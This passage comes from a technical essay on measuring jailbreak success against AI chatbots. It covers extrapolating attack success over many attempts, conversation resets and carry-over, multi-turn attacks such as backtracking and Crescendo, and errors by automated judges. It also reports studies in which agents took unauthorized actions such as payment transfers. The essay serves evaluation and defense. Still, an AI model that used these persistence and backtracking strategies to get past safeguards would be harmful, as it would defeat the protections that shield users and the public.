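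Biroli proposes a different distribution, in which the logarithms of the success rates follow a bell curve. It has fewer rates extremely close to zero than a Beta distribution. Its average error was a factor of 1.04 to 1.23, but Biroli fitted it to 300 replies to each of the 100 versions. That makes 30,000 replies per request, three times the 10,000 attempts it had to predict, so the result is better evidence about the shape of the curve than about how to save money. The long runs also added random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot can't do.

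### When the Beta distribution does not fit

Feng and colleagues tested statistically whether a Beta distribution could have produced their counts. Nine of the twelve combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. They suggest that the problem cases had too many requests with rates near 0 or 1. The two failures had prediction errors of only 0.5 and 2.3 points, while the marginal case had the largest error of the twelve, 6 points.

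Zhang and colleagues had a worse result when they adapted the method to an attack on Llama 3.1 8B protected by the SAGE defense. Their fitted curve gave 55% success within 100 attempts, but they had measured 67%. For 1,000 attempts it gave 64.5%, which is lower than the rate they had measured for 100. They attribute the error to some requests succeeding on nearly every attempt while many others succeeded only rarely. They also fitted the curve by matching averages instead of using SABER's likelihood method, so their result doesn't directly test SABER. They drew no conclusions about budgets above 100 attempts.

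The anchored version would have hidden this problem because it always matches the measured rate at n attempts. A tester can check for a poor fit by fitting the curve to 30 of the 100 stored attempts and comparing its prediction for all 100 with the measured rate. A curve that fails this check is no use for larger budgets, though passing doesn't guarantee a good prediction for 10,000 attempts.

A Beta distribution also implies that every request will eventually succeed, since it gives no request a rate of exactly zero. Some requests may be impossible to break with a given attack, for example because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share π of requests never succeeds:

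$$\text{ASR@}N \approx (1-\pi)\left(1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}N^{-\alpha}\right)$$

If π were 10% in the earlier example, success within 1,000 attempts would be 80% instead of 89%, and it could never exceed 90%. But π is hard to estimate, because a request with no successes in 100 attempts might have a success rate of zero or of one in 10,000. A patient attacker could eventually succeed only in the second case. Even 10,000 attempts may not be enough to tell the two apart. When Biroli required two judges to agree on a success, 43 of the 400 requests on the 7B model never succeeded.

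Kazdan and colleagues recommend using more of the test's attempts on the requests that have succeeded least often. Whether a request succeeds on 25% or 75% of attempts makes almost no difference to its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, but the difference between 0.01% and 1% matters a lot. In their simulations, this approach helped most when a few very hard requests were mixed with many easy ones. On real test sets, they had difficulty separating its benefit from that of the better curve.

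Judge errors distort predictions most on these hard requests. Biroli labeled a sample of replies by hand, and on the 20 hardest requests for the 3B model, only 2 of the 97 replies that one judge alone had flagged were harmful. That judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of replies to these requests. At that rate, a chatbot that always refused would still appear to fail within 300 attempts on more than 98% of such requests, so extrapolation would predict the judge's mistakes.

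### Attackers who adapt or lose access

SABER assumes that the chance of success on a request stays the same across attempts, but an attacker who reads the refusals and changes tactics can raise it. Kazdan and colleagues say that their model excludes adaptive jailbreaking. Each fitted α applies to one combination of attack, chatbot, judge and test set, and Feng and colleagues' values ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. A prediction for one attack can therefore be too low for someone who switches to another when the first stops working.

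Account suspensions have the opposite effect. If a developer closes an account after 50 suspicious messages, an attacker needs 20 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. SABER has no term for suspensions, so its figure for 1,000 attempts applies only to someone who can open enough accounts or who runs the model on their own computer.

### Whether the last requests give way slowly or quickly

Under a power law, some requests hold out for a very long time. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, work from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describe a second possibility, in which the unbroken share eventually shrinks exponentially:

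$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$$

Here ν plays the same role as SABER's α, and C is a constant. If μ is zero, only the power law remains. The value of μ depends on the requests with the lowest success rates. If some rates are arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero, because for any budget there are requests that can withstand it. If every request has at least some minimum rate, none is likely to withstand a large budget. With a minimum of 1% per attempt, μ is about 0.01, and the unbroken share after 1,000 attempts can't exceed 0.99^1000, or 0.004%, compared with 11% under the power law in the earlier example.

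In Halder and colleagues' experiments, a strong attack could move a model from the first pattern to the second. Llama 3.2 3B departed clearly from a power law under attack, while a stronger model that they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to one. If this holds generally, SABER is most likely to underestimate the danger when a strong attack is used against a weak model.

Biroli argues that the exponential pattern may come from the finite size of the test set. Any finite set has one hardest request, and once the others have almost certainly succeeded, the unbroken share depends on that request alone. Its chance of remaining unbroken after N attempts is (1 − p)^N, which is exponential. On the Qwen 3B model, with the more lenient judge, the change to this pattern came at around 100 attempts. When Biroli recalculated the curve for subsets of the 400 requests, the change came later in larger subsets,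 as this explanation predicts.

This is good evidence about Biroli's own data, but it doesn't rule out a real minimum rate in the models that Halder and colleagues attacked. The right curve also depends on what is being estimated. The exponential drop is real for the success rate on those 400 requests, but for all the harmful requests that people might make, it may have more to do with which requests the tester happened to include.

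### Rare failures among many users

A developer may worry less about one person repeating a request 10,000 times than about 10,000 people each sending a different message once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the second case in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each message draws a harmful answer, then predict that probability for the riskiest message in a much larger collection.

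Jones and colleagues found that if Q(n) is the probability of a harmful answer that only one message in n exceeds, −ln Q(n) roughly follows a power law in n. Suppose one message in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of drawing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The negative logarithms are 6.9 and 4.6, a fall of a third. Under the power law, each further tenfold increase in n brings another fall of a third, which gives a 4.6% chance for the riskiest message in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000. The researchers fit the power law to the ten riskiest messages in the small test.

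They tested this on messages asking about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 messages to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is much less accurate than SABER, whose error was a few percentage points, but they were predicting failures too rare to appear reliably in the small test. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword instead of sampling and judging whole replies, so the results are less direct evidence about useful harmful answers.

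Predictions of success on nearly all requests within a large budget depend on the hardest requests, while predictions of the chatbot's first failure among many different messages depend on the easiest. This may be why a bell curve for the logarithms worked well for Biroli, while a related bell-curve model did worse than the power law for Jones and colleagues. Their bell-curve predictions of the highest risk were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the power law.

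Jones and colleagues also assume that attackers do not adapt and that the small test contains the same kinds of messages as real use. Because the line is based on only ten messages, replacing a few of them can change the prediction considerably. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* builds on this work with a way to estimate each message's risk using less computation. The study used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests (7,725 messages), and used 30% of these messages to predict the risks among the rest.

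## Resetting the conversation between attempts

The formula for success within K, and the predictions built on it, assume that a failed attempt does not change the next one's chance of success. That is true only if nothing from the failed attempt reaches the next. A language model stores nothing between replies, so the chatbot's software gives it the whole conversation so far each time. Three refusals earlier in a chat are therefore part of the input for the fourth answer. Any effect they have on that answer is called carry-over. A tester can prevent it by resetting, which means starting a new conversation before each attempt.

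### What survives from one attempt to the next

A tester can use a chatbot through a consumer website or a programming interface (API), which lets a program send messages directly. Clearing the message history is easy in both, but four other things can remain afterward.

| What can persist | Through an API | On a consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Message history | Send only the new message, and leave out any identifier that links it to a stored conversation | Open a new chat |
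| Memory feature, which saves notes from earlier chats | Usually absent unless the tester's own software adds one | Switch it off and delete saved notes, or use a temporary chat if the site has one |
| System prompt, the instructions placed before the user's first message | Keep it the same and store its text with the results | Clear any personal instructions, and record the date, since the developer's own text is usually hidden and can change |
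| Account flags, limits and bans | Record the account, the order of attempts and every warning or error | The same, since a new chat does not clear them |
| Random seed, the number that fixes the random draws | Leave it unset or change it each time, and record it | Usually no control |

A fixed seed makes attempts too similar, though it doesn't let one influence the next. In its first run, *Depth, Not Breadth* used a fixed seed and a temperature of 0, which made all 100 attempts identical.

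Testers usually can't see whether their account has been flagged. If a developer tightens its filters for an account after 200 suspicious messages, every later attempt tests a more heavily filtered system than the earlier ones did. Sending the requests in random order keeps this change from being concentrated in one category of request. Repeating some of the earliest attempts at the end can reveal that something has changed, though not what. Opening new accounts to escape a ban may break the developer's terms, so a tester who expects a ban should arrange research access first.

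Every new conversation starts with the system prompt, so a reset returns the chatbot to the state that prompt creates. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how changing the system prompt affects attack success. They prepared attack prompts against seven open models with default settings, then sent the same prompts again after adding one of five system prompts, each describing a personality trait. With one attack, the success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%. With another, the rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2%. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the rate above the default.

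No personality trait was consistently safer. The conscientious personality raised the jailbreak rate on Llama 2 7B by 56 percentage points under one attack but did not raise it under another. These are old, small models, and quoting the most extreme of five results exaggerates the typical effect. But Park and colleagues also tried 15 role descriptions of the kind users share with each other, which changed the default jailbreak rate of 14% by between −10 and +50 percentage points. A jailbreak rate measured with an empty system prompt is therefore weak evidence about a product that a business has built on the same model with its own instructions.

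### Three designs

The simplest design starts a new conversation for every attempt. It measures how often a new conversation produces the forbidden answer, and therefore how many conversations an attacker would need. Because no attempt can affect another, the tester can run them in any order or all at once.

In the second design, the tester keeps asking in one continuing conversation, and every refusal stays in the history. This measures whether the chatbot complies when someone persists, as many ordinary users do after a refusal.

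The third design deletes each refused turn before the next try but keeps the successful ones. It suits an attacker who knows how to edit a chat. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, called this backtracking. When testing chat websites by hand, they edited and resubmitted most refused messages, and started a new session where the site had no editing feature. They allowed at most four attempts per task.

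Backtracking can be far more effective than starting over, because the attacker keeps the progress already made. Suppose a conversation must get through three steps, and the chatbot refuses at each step half the time. A tester who starts a new conversation after each refusal has a 12.5% chance of success per conversation, and a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in four conversations, which take at most 12 messages. A tester who deletes each refusal and tries again, attempting each step up to four times, also sends at most 12 messages, but has a 94% chance of passing each step and an 82% chance of passing all three.

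The finished conversation would show three messages and no refusals. Reporting only that conversation would hide up to nine failed tries, so the log has to include deleted messages.

### What carry-over does to the formula

Suppose a fresh attempt has a 20% chance of success and the tester allows five attempts. If the tester doesn't reset the conversation between them, the first attempt still has a 20% chance, but earlier refusals may change the chance for the other four.

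| Chance of success after a refusal | Calculation | Success within five |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, because refusals make the chatbot more guarded | 1 − 0.8 × 0.95⁴ | 35% |
| 20%, because the tester resets each time | 1 − 0.8⁵ | 67% |
| 35%, because refusals make it more willing | 1 − 0.8 × 0.65⁴ | 86% |

All three chatbots have the same success rate on the first attempt. The general formula is

$$\text{success within } K = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i)$$

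where $p_i$ is the chance that attempt i succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed. The usual formula, 1 − (1 − p)^K, is the special case in which every $p_i$ is the same. Without resets, a tester has to measure each $p_i$ in conversations that have actually reached that point.

Carry-over also rules out the counting method for estimating success within a smaller budget, because that method treats every ordering of the stored attempts as equally likely. If the attempts were consecutive messages in one conversation, shuffling them would produce conversations that never took place. Success thresholds have a similar problem, because one success in a conversation can make the next more likely. When that happens, three successes out of five are weaker evidence than three independent successes.

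The success rate can fall within a conversation even if refusals don't make the chatbot more guarded, because the easier requests drop out as they succeed. Suppose half the requests in a test set have a 40% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the other half never succeed, and there is no carry-over between attempts. The success rate is 20% on the first attempt. Among the requests still unbroken, it is 15% on the second and 11% on the third.

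To separate the two explanations, a tester can retry every request that the chatbot refused on the first attempt, choosing at random whether to retry it in the same conversation or a new one. The two groups of requests are then equally hard on average, so a difference in their success rates on the second attempt must come from the conversation history.

### Experiments that vary the history

In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) tested the same final message with and without the conversation before it. They wrote 1,500 five-turn scenarios, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content, in which harmless questions led up to a forbidden request. They sent all five messages in order in one version and only the last message, through an API call with no history, in the other. An AI judge, which agreed with human reviewers on 98% of a sample, assessed the replies.

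| Model | Illegal activities: last message alone | With history | Offensive content: last message alone | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
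| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Conversation history raised the rate by about 32 points for two OpenAI models on illegal activities and barely changed it for the Google and Anthropic models. For GPT-5 Mini, it raised the rate by 12.5 points on illegal activities but lowered it by 10.6 points on offensive content, so the average of the two categories moved by less than one point.

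Instead of sending five messages in one conversation, a user could send the last message five times, each in a new conversation. For GPT-4o Mini, a 0.7% chance of success per attempt gives at most a 3.5% chance within five attempts, so the 33.5% success rate on illegal activities must come from the conversation history. For GPT-4o, a 27.4% chance per attempt could give anything from 27% to 80% within five, depending on how the chances vary between requests. The 59.4% success rate with history falls inside that range, so five attempts in new conversations might have worked as well.

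All the scenarios in a category follow one template, which Kumarappan and Mujoo chose after testing several for effectiveness. The study therefore covers many topics but only two kinds of conversation, and its models are now old. It also measures the effect of a conversation designed to go well, and a string of refusals may have a different effect.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested how an earlier refusal affects later compliance on nine commercial models in August 2026. Each trial was a new conversation ending in one of 60 questions, and only the turn before the question varied. Jordan ran each version of each question ten times per model. When the earlier turn was a refused request on an unrelated topic, compliance with the final question rose by 16.8 points on Claude Opus 5 and 10.7 on Claude Opus 4.5. It fell by 11.8 to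 30.5 points on five other models.

All nine models complied more often after refusing a more extreme version of the same question than after refusing an unrelated request, by 0.7 to 22.8 percentage points. Compared with a fresh conversation, some models still complied more often and others less often. Opus 5's compliance rate rose from 29.3% to 65.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Both of the shifts described in the 20% example therefore occur in current models.

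The 60 questions asked for a negative opinion about real institutions, which is much milder than asking for instructions for a crime. Jordan also used requests from public test sets that the models sometimes refused, leaving out the most harmful ones. On these, no model became significantly more willing to comply after refusing a larger version, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. For the kind of request in a jailbreak test, a refusal in the history probably makes another refusal more likely on most models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* when they kept the last message fixed and inserted a refusal earlier in the conversation.

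Even a harmless earlier turn can change how often a model complies. In Jordan's main experiment, first answering a factual question on the same topic lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 29.8% of the questions when they came first, 0.3% after a factual question and 13.8% after refusing the more extreme version. That refusal lowered compliance compared with a fresh conversation but raised it compared with one that began with a factual question, so a study of carry-over needs the fresh conversation as its baseline. The result is also a reason never to run a whole test set in one chat, since each request would change the conditions for the next.

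Weaker evidence comes from tests that recorded refusals without assigning them. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) ran five-turn conversations in seven languages with six models. By the fifth turn, 54.7% of the conversations had produced an unsafe answer. Among the 29% that opened with a refusal, the figure was 6.6%, which implies about 74% for the rest. Some of this gap may be carry-over from the first refusal, and the researchers interpret it that way. But chatbots also refuse harder requests more often. In addition, many of the other conversations had already succeeded on the first turn, which is impossible for a conversation that opens with a refusal.

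The average effect of conversation history can hide large differences between attacks. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that make payments, compared single messages with multi-turn conversations. In one category of attack, unpermitted transfers rose from 1 in 2,184 single-message trials to 112 in 2,183 multi-turn trials. In another, they rose only from 5 in 18,885 to 13 in 17,666. *APort Vault* recommends publishing results by technique, which lets readers see when one attack accounts for most of the rise.

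A corrective message in the same conversation does not reliably replace a reset. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight tool-using agents that resumed half-finished tasks after either a neutral reminder or a reminder to check safety and permissions. The share of risky tasks in which an agent took the unauthorized action both with the neutral reminder and with the safety reminder ranged from 1.0% for Qwen3.6 27B to 85.7% for Qwen3 14B. The safety reminder often failed, but these percentages don't measure how much of the behavior the earlier jailbreak caused, because they include the half of the runs in which harmless text replaced the jailbreak.

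### One attempt or ten

A test's published jailbreak rate can be several times higher if it counts conversations rather than rounds. In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), an AI attacker pursued five forbidden requests against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with one conversation for each combination of request and model. Each conversation kept its full history and lasted up to ten rounds, stopping early if a panel of three AI judges declared a jailbreak. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, a rate of 26.7% per conversation. The conversations ran to 115 rounds in total, so the rate per round was about 3.5%.

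Three of the 15 conversations succeeded in the first round, and one of the remaining 12 succeeded in the second, after a refusal. The other 11 did not succeed in any later round. If every round had kept the first round's 20% chance of success, 89% of conversations would have succeeded within ten rounds.

Most of the 11 unsuccessful conversations settled into firm refusals by the later rounds, which may be because refusals reinforce each other. The choice of requests may also explain it, since two of the five never succeeded against any model and account for six of the 11 conversations. The later attacks may also have been weaker, because Owiredu-Ashley had trained the attacker on single messages and it tended to drift from its goal in long conversations. Since no group of conversations was reset, the data can't separate these causes, and 15 conversations are too few for a reliable rate.

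Counting a conversation as one attempt can also make a multi-turn attack look more effective than it is. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success within five turns, compared with 35% for a single turn, and attributes the gain to the attack adapting. But if all requests were equally hard, at least one of five fresh attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed 88% of the time. The gain could therefore come from adapting, from having five chances or from both. In Singhania and colleagues' study, the rate at turn t includes any unsafe answer up to that turn, so it cannot fall as conversations get longer, even if each extra turn is less dangerous than the last.

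*SEMA-Auto* (2026), a paper on an automated multi-turn attack, explains how to compare multi-turn attacks with single-message ones. If a success at any of N turns counts, the multi-turn success rate should be compared with the single-message success rate within N attempts. A multi-turn attack that scores lower than this is weaker than repeating single messages. If only the final turn counts, the comparison should be with a single attempt. *SEMA-Auto* uses this final-turn rule to compare all attacks on equal terms.

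Scoring only the final turn can miss a successful jailbreak, because an attacker who gets a harmful answer on turn three still has it if the chatbot refuses on turn ten. *SEMA-Auto* argues that an attack that continues after a success has failed to detect it. This is a fair point about automated attacks, but a person reading the replies would often recognize the answer and stop. Counting a success at any turn is better for estimating the danger to the public, provided the tester also reports the number of turns.

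The most useful convention is to count everything between two resets as one attempt, so a ten-turn conversation is one attempt that used ten messages. Separate conversations can be treated as independent, so the usual formula gives the chance of success within K conversations for each request. The formula doesn't apply to turns within a conversation, because they depend on each other. *TRACE* (2026) describes tests that work this way, with three conversations per request, each capped at seven or ten turns. All three run even if the first succeeds, so the per-attempt success rate can still be calculated.

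Comparisons with single-message attacks should match the number of messages. For example, three conversations of up to ten turns should be compared with 30 fresh messages. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) gives multi-turn attacks one conversation of up to five turns and single-message attacks a similar number of calls to the target model. PAIR, one of the single-message attacks, gets five tries, each sent to the target without the earlier ones.

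Cisco, a networking and security company, publishes single-turn and multi-turn rates for the same models. Readers need both the number of conversations and the number of messages to compare such rates. *EvalSafetyGap* advises against combining single-attempt, multi-attempt and multi-turn rates into one curve unless the attacks, judges and sampling rules are the same.

### Giving multi-turn attacks the same budget

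Multi-turn attacks also differ in how often they may retry a message, go back to an earlier turn or start again with a new plan. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five published attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first with the settings from the original papers, which allowed up to 50 interactions with the target model. They then limited every attack to ten interactions in total, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Finally, they applied the same standard of success to all five, counting a jailbreak only if three AI judges agreed. These are the results for GPT-4o:

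| Attack | Original budget, own judge | At most 10 interactions, own judge | At most 10 interactions, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo moved from fourth place to first. ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half when it could no longer start over with a new plan, while Crescendo had apparently made little use of its larger budget. The budget explained only part of the change in ranking, since CoA still narrowly led when each attack kept its own judge, and stricter judging caused most of FITD's fall. The final order also depended on the target. On GPT-5, XTeaming came first with 25.2%, ahead of Crescendo with 18.3%.

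In another experiment, Zhang, Wei and colleagues compared an attack that followed a new plan in each run with one that repeated the same plan and relied on random variation in the wording. After enough complete runs, the two reached similar success rates. Restarts are therefore useful even without a new plan, and a budget that doesn't count them will understate how many chances an attack had.

### When to reset

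Resetting the conversation lets testers count each attempt as a separate trial. They can then estimate a per-attempt success rate, calculate the success rate within any smaller budget and extrapolate to a larger one. Another team can also repeat the test without reproducing a particular sequence of refusals.

The objection to resetting is that real users rarely start a new chat for each attempt. They continue in the same one, refer to earlier answers and rephrase their requests. A test using only isolated messages would have put GPT-4o Mini's failure rate on Kumarappan and Mujoo's illegal requests at 0.7% and missed the 33.5% rate that appeared after four harmless questions.

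A test that never resets the conversation has the opposite weakness, because it misses attackers who open a new chat after a refusal. In the 20% example, if a first refusal lowers the chance of success on each later attempt in the same conversation to 5%, a tester who never resets reports 35% success within five attempts, but an attacker who resets after every refusal achieves 67%. If a first refusal instead raises that chance to 35%, a tester who always resets reports 67%, but an attacker who continues the conversation achieves 86%. Estimating the worst case requires both designs, with the same number of messages in each.

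A tester who can use only one method, either with or without resets, can get much of the benefit of both by making each attempt a whole conversation and resetting between conversations. The history can build up within an attempt, as it does for real users, while the attempts remain independent. Testers should log every message, including deleted ones, and the turn on which each success occurred, so that readers can also work out the results for shorter conversations.

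## Judging the answers when there are many of them

The calculations so far assume that every verdict is correct. But no judge is perfect, and a large test can need more than a million verdicts.

### Kinds of judge

The judge that needs the least computing power is a word filter. It searches each reply for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts a jailbreak whenever it finds none. The filter always gives the same result for the same reply, but Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a reply can avoid those phrases and still contain nothing useful.

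Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, give an example of a chatbot that laughs wickedly, agrees to help and then only repeats the request in fragments. They also tried to reproduce an earlier study's 43% success rate for an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic before sending them to GPT-4. That study had printed the opening of what looked like bomb-making instructions, but the full replies in the new test contained no usable information about explosives.

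Trained classifiers are AI models that learn from labeled examples. Some are general moderation filters, which detect toxic or dangerous language and can miss a harmful answer written in neutral words. Others, such as the HarmBench classifier, learn to recognize whether a reply fulfills the request.

A third kind of judge is a general-purpose AI model given written instructions. JailbreakBench's judge is told to give a single verdict, and StrongREJECT's is told to rate separately how specific and how convincing the reply is. JADES, a newer judge, splits the request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each.

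Human experts set the standard for the other judges, but they are slow and expensive. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on labels for 1,361 replies, with five people rating each. At that price, labeling a test with 1.59 million replies would cost about $2.9 million.

They compared these labels with automated judges' scores, on a scale from 0 (no jailbreak) to 1 (complete jailbreak). They also ranked 17 attacks by each judge's scores and by the human scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and a negative correlation means the judge tended to put the attacks in the opposite order.

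| Judge | Average difference from human score | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| AI model with StrongREJECT instructions | +0.01 | 0.85 |

StrongREJECT's developers ran this comparison on their own requests, but StrongREJECT also did well in Mu's independent test. Mu ran six judges on two sets of answers that people had already labeled. One set had 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none an outright refusal, and people had labeled 73 as jailbreaks. JADES matched the human labels on 95.2% of the answers, StrongREJECT on 93.0% and JailbreakBench on 85.5%. A judge that never flagged anything would have matched 78%. JailbreakBench's published scores imply that it flagged 85 answers and was wrong about 30 of them.

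People can also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 audit of AI judges, told its human labelers to count an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. StrongREJECT, by contrast, is meant to measure useful help. Nguyen and colleagues note that the right definition depends on the kind of harm. Help with a crime may need to be correct to do harm, whereas a harassing message does harm as soon as someone sends it.

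### How retries magnify errors

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and a chatbot refuses a certain request every time. The chance that the judge flags at least one of K answers is

$$1-0.98^K$$

If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false flag is 18% over ten harmless answers and 87% over 100. To keep that chance below 5%, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless answer in 2,000 for 100 attempts, or one in 195,000 for 10,000 attempts.

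Missed jailbreaks don't accumulate this way. If the judge overlooks 20% of harmful answers and a request draws five of them, the judge will miss all five only about once in 3,000 cases. As the budget grows, false alarms therefore tend to outweigh misses, and the measured rate becomes too high.

The 87% figure assumes that the judge is equally likely to err on every request. If all its errors came from 2% of the requests, where it flagged every answer, the share of requests wrongly flagged would stay at 2% however many attempts the tester made. The error rate also depends on the kind of answers being judged. JADES wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed jailbreaks in Mu's set of 330, but these were hard cases without plain refusals. It would probably make fewer mistakes on a chatbot that usually refuses outright.

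Apparent successes are most suspect when they come only after many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers. If it flags 10% of the answers to a request, about 5% of those flags are wrong, but if it flags 1%, about half are. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes this pattern in AI models' answers to mathematics problems. When human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had accepted, a larger share were wrong for problems that had needed more attempts.

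False alarms can also change which attack looks best. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five attacks on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT classifier had flagged. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest success rate according to the classifier. Multiplying each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that were really harmful gave Best-of-N the lowest rate.

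That correction can be too severe when a request has several flagged answers, because one harmful answer is enough for the request to count as broken. If 40% of flagged answers are harmful and the errors are independent, a request with one flagged answer has a 40% chance of being broken, while a request with five has a 92% chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

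The same audit tested four other judges on a balanced sample of harmful and harmless answers, and on average they did little better than chance. One judge had already labeled every answer in the sample harmful, so the test was a poor measure of how well the others recognize ordinary refusals. Adding more judges did not reliably fix the errors, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong verdict. Asking one judge for several verdicts on the same answer, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes, also does not remove a mistake that the judge makes every time.

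### One experiment, three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 requests. They scored the results with three judges: a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and the AI model Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions. The table shows the share of requests that each judge counted as broken. The figures for attacks combine all three models. The last row comes from the repetition test described earlier, which used only Llama 2.

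| Test | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation attack | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception attack | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion attack | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Unmodified requests to Llama 2, one answer each | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unmodified requests to Llama 2, 100 answers each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

With one answer per request, all three judges gave Llama 2 a jailbreak rate of zero. With 100 answers per request, their rates differed widely. The judge that looks for listed refusal phrases gave 100%, which means only that every request drew at least one answer without such a phrase, and some of those answers were incoherent. Qwen3-30B's rate was the closest to the 42% from the researchers' informal reading.

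The translation attack ranked first of the eight under the word filter and the classifier, and last under Qwen3-30B. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 answers selected for the classifier only translated the request back into English. But the classifier was stricter than Qwen3-30B on DeepInception, finding no successes while Qwen3-30B found 56 out of 150.

Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed another ranking, even though Qwen3-30B was the judge throughout. On Vicuna, an attack called rewriting initially succeeded 64% of the time and DeepInception 32%, but rewriting could generate up to 25 answers per request and DeepInception only one. When both could generate up to five, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. The new limit also cut rewriting's five separate searches to one, so it's unclear from this experiment how much of its drop came from having fewer answers.

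Nguyen and colleagues used only small open models and 50 requests, and they didn't repeat the full experiment to see how much the results vary by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 96% and 2.7%, but smaller differences are less certain. They also didn't check Qwen3-30B's verdicts against independent human labels. Qwen3-30B had also written the prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranked first under its verdicts.

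### Correcting a one-attempt rate

If a tester knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can correct the success rate for single attempts. Let α be the true success rate, the share of answers that really are jailbreaks. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those jailbreaks that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other answers that it flags by mistake. On average,

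$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose 1% of answers are jailbreaks, and the judge flags 90% of jailbreaks and 2% of other answers. The judge then flags about 2.9% of all answers (0.9% correctly and 1.98% wrongly), which is nearly three times the true rate. With these error rates, the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below about 17% and too low when it is above that. Judge error is therefore likely to make a well-defended chatbot look worse than it is.

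Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, half of the attacks on each system succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet it reports a success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. These figures imply a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second. They also cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors for a harmful one, but rarely made that error on other models.

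Solving the formula for α gives the correction:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction requires the judge's TPR to be higher than its FPR, meaning the judge must do better than random guessing.

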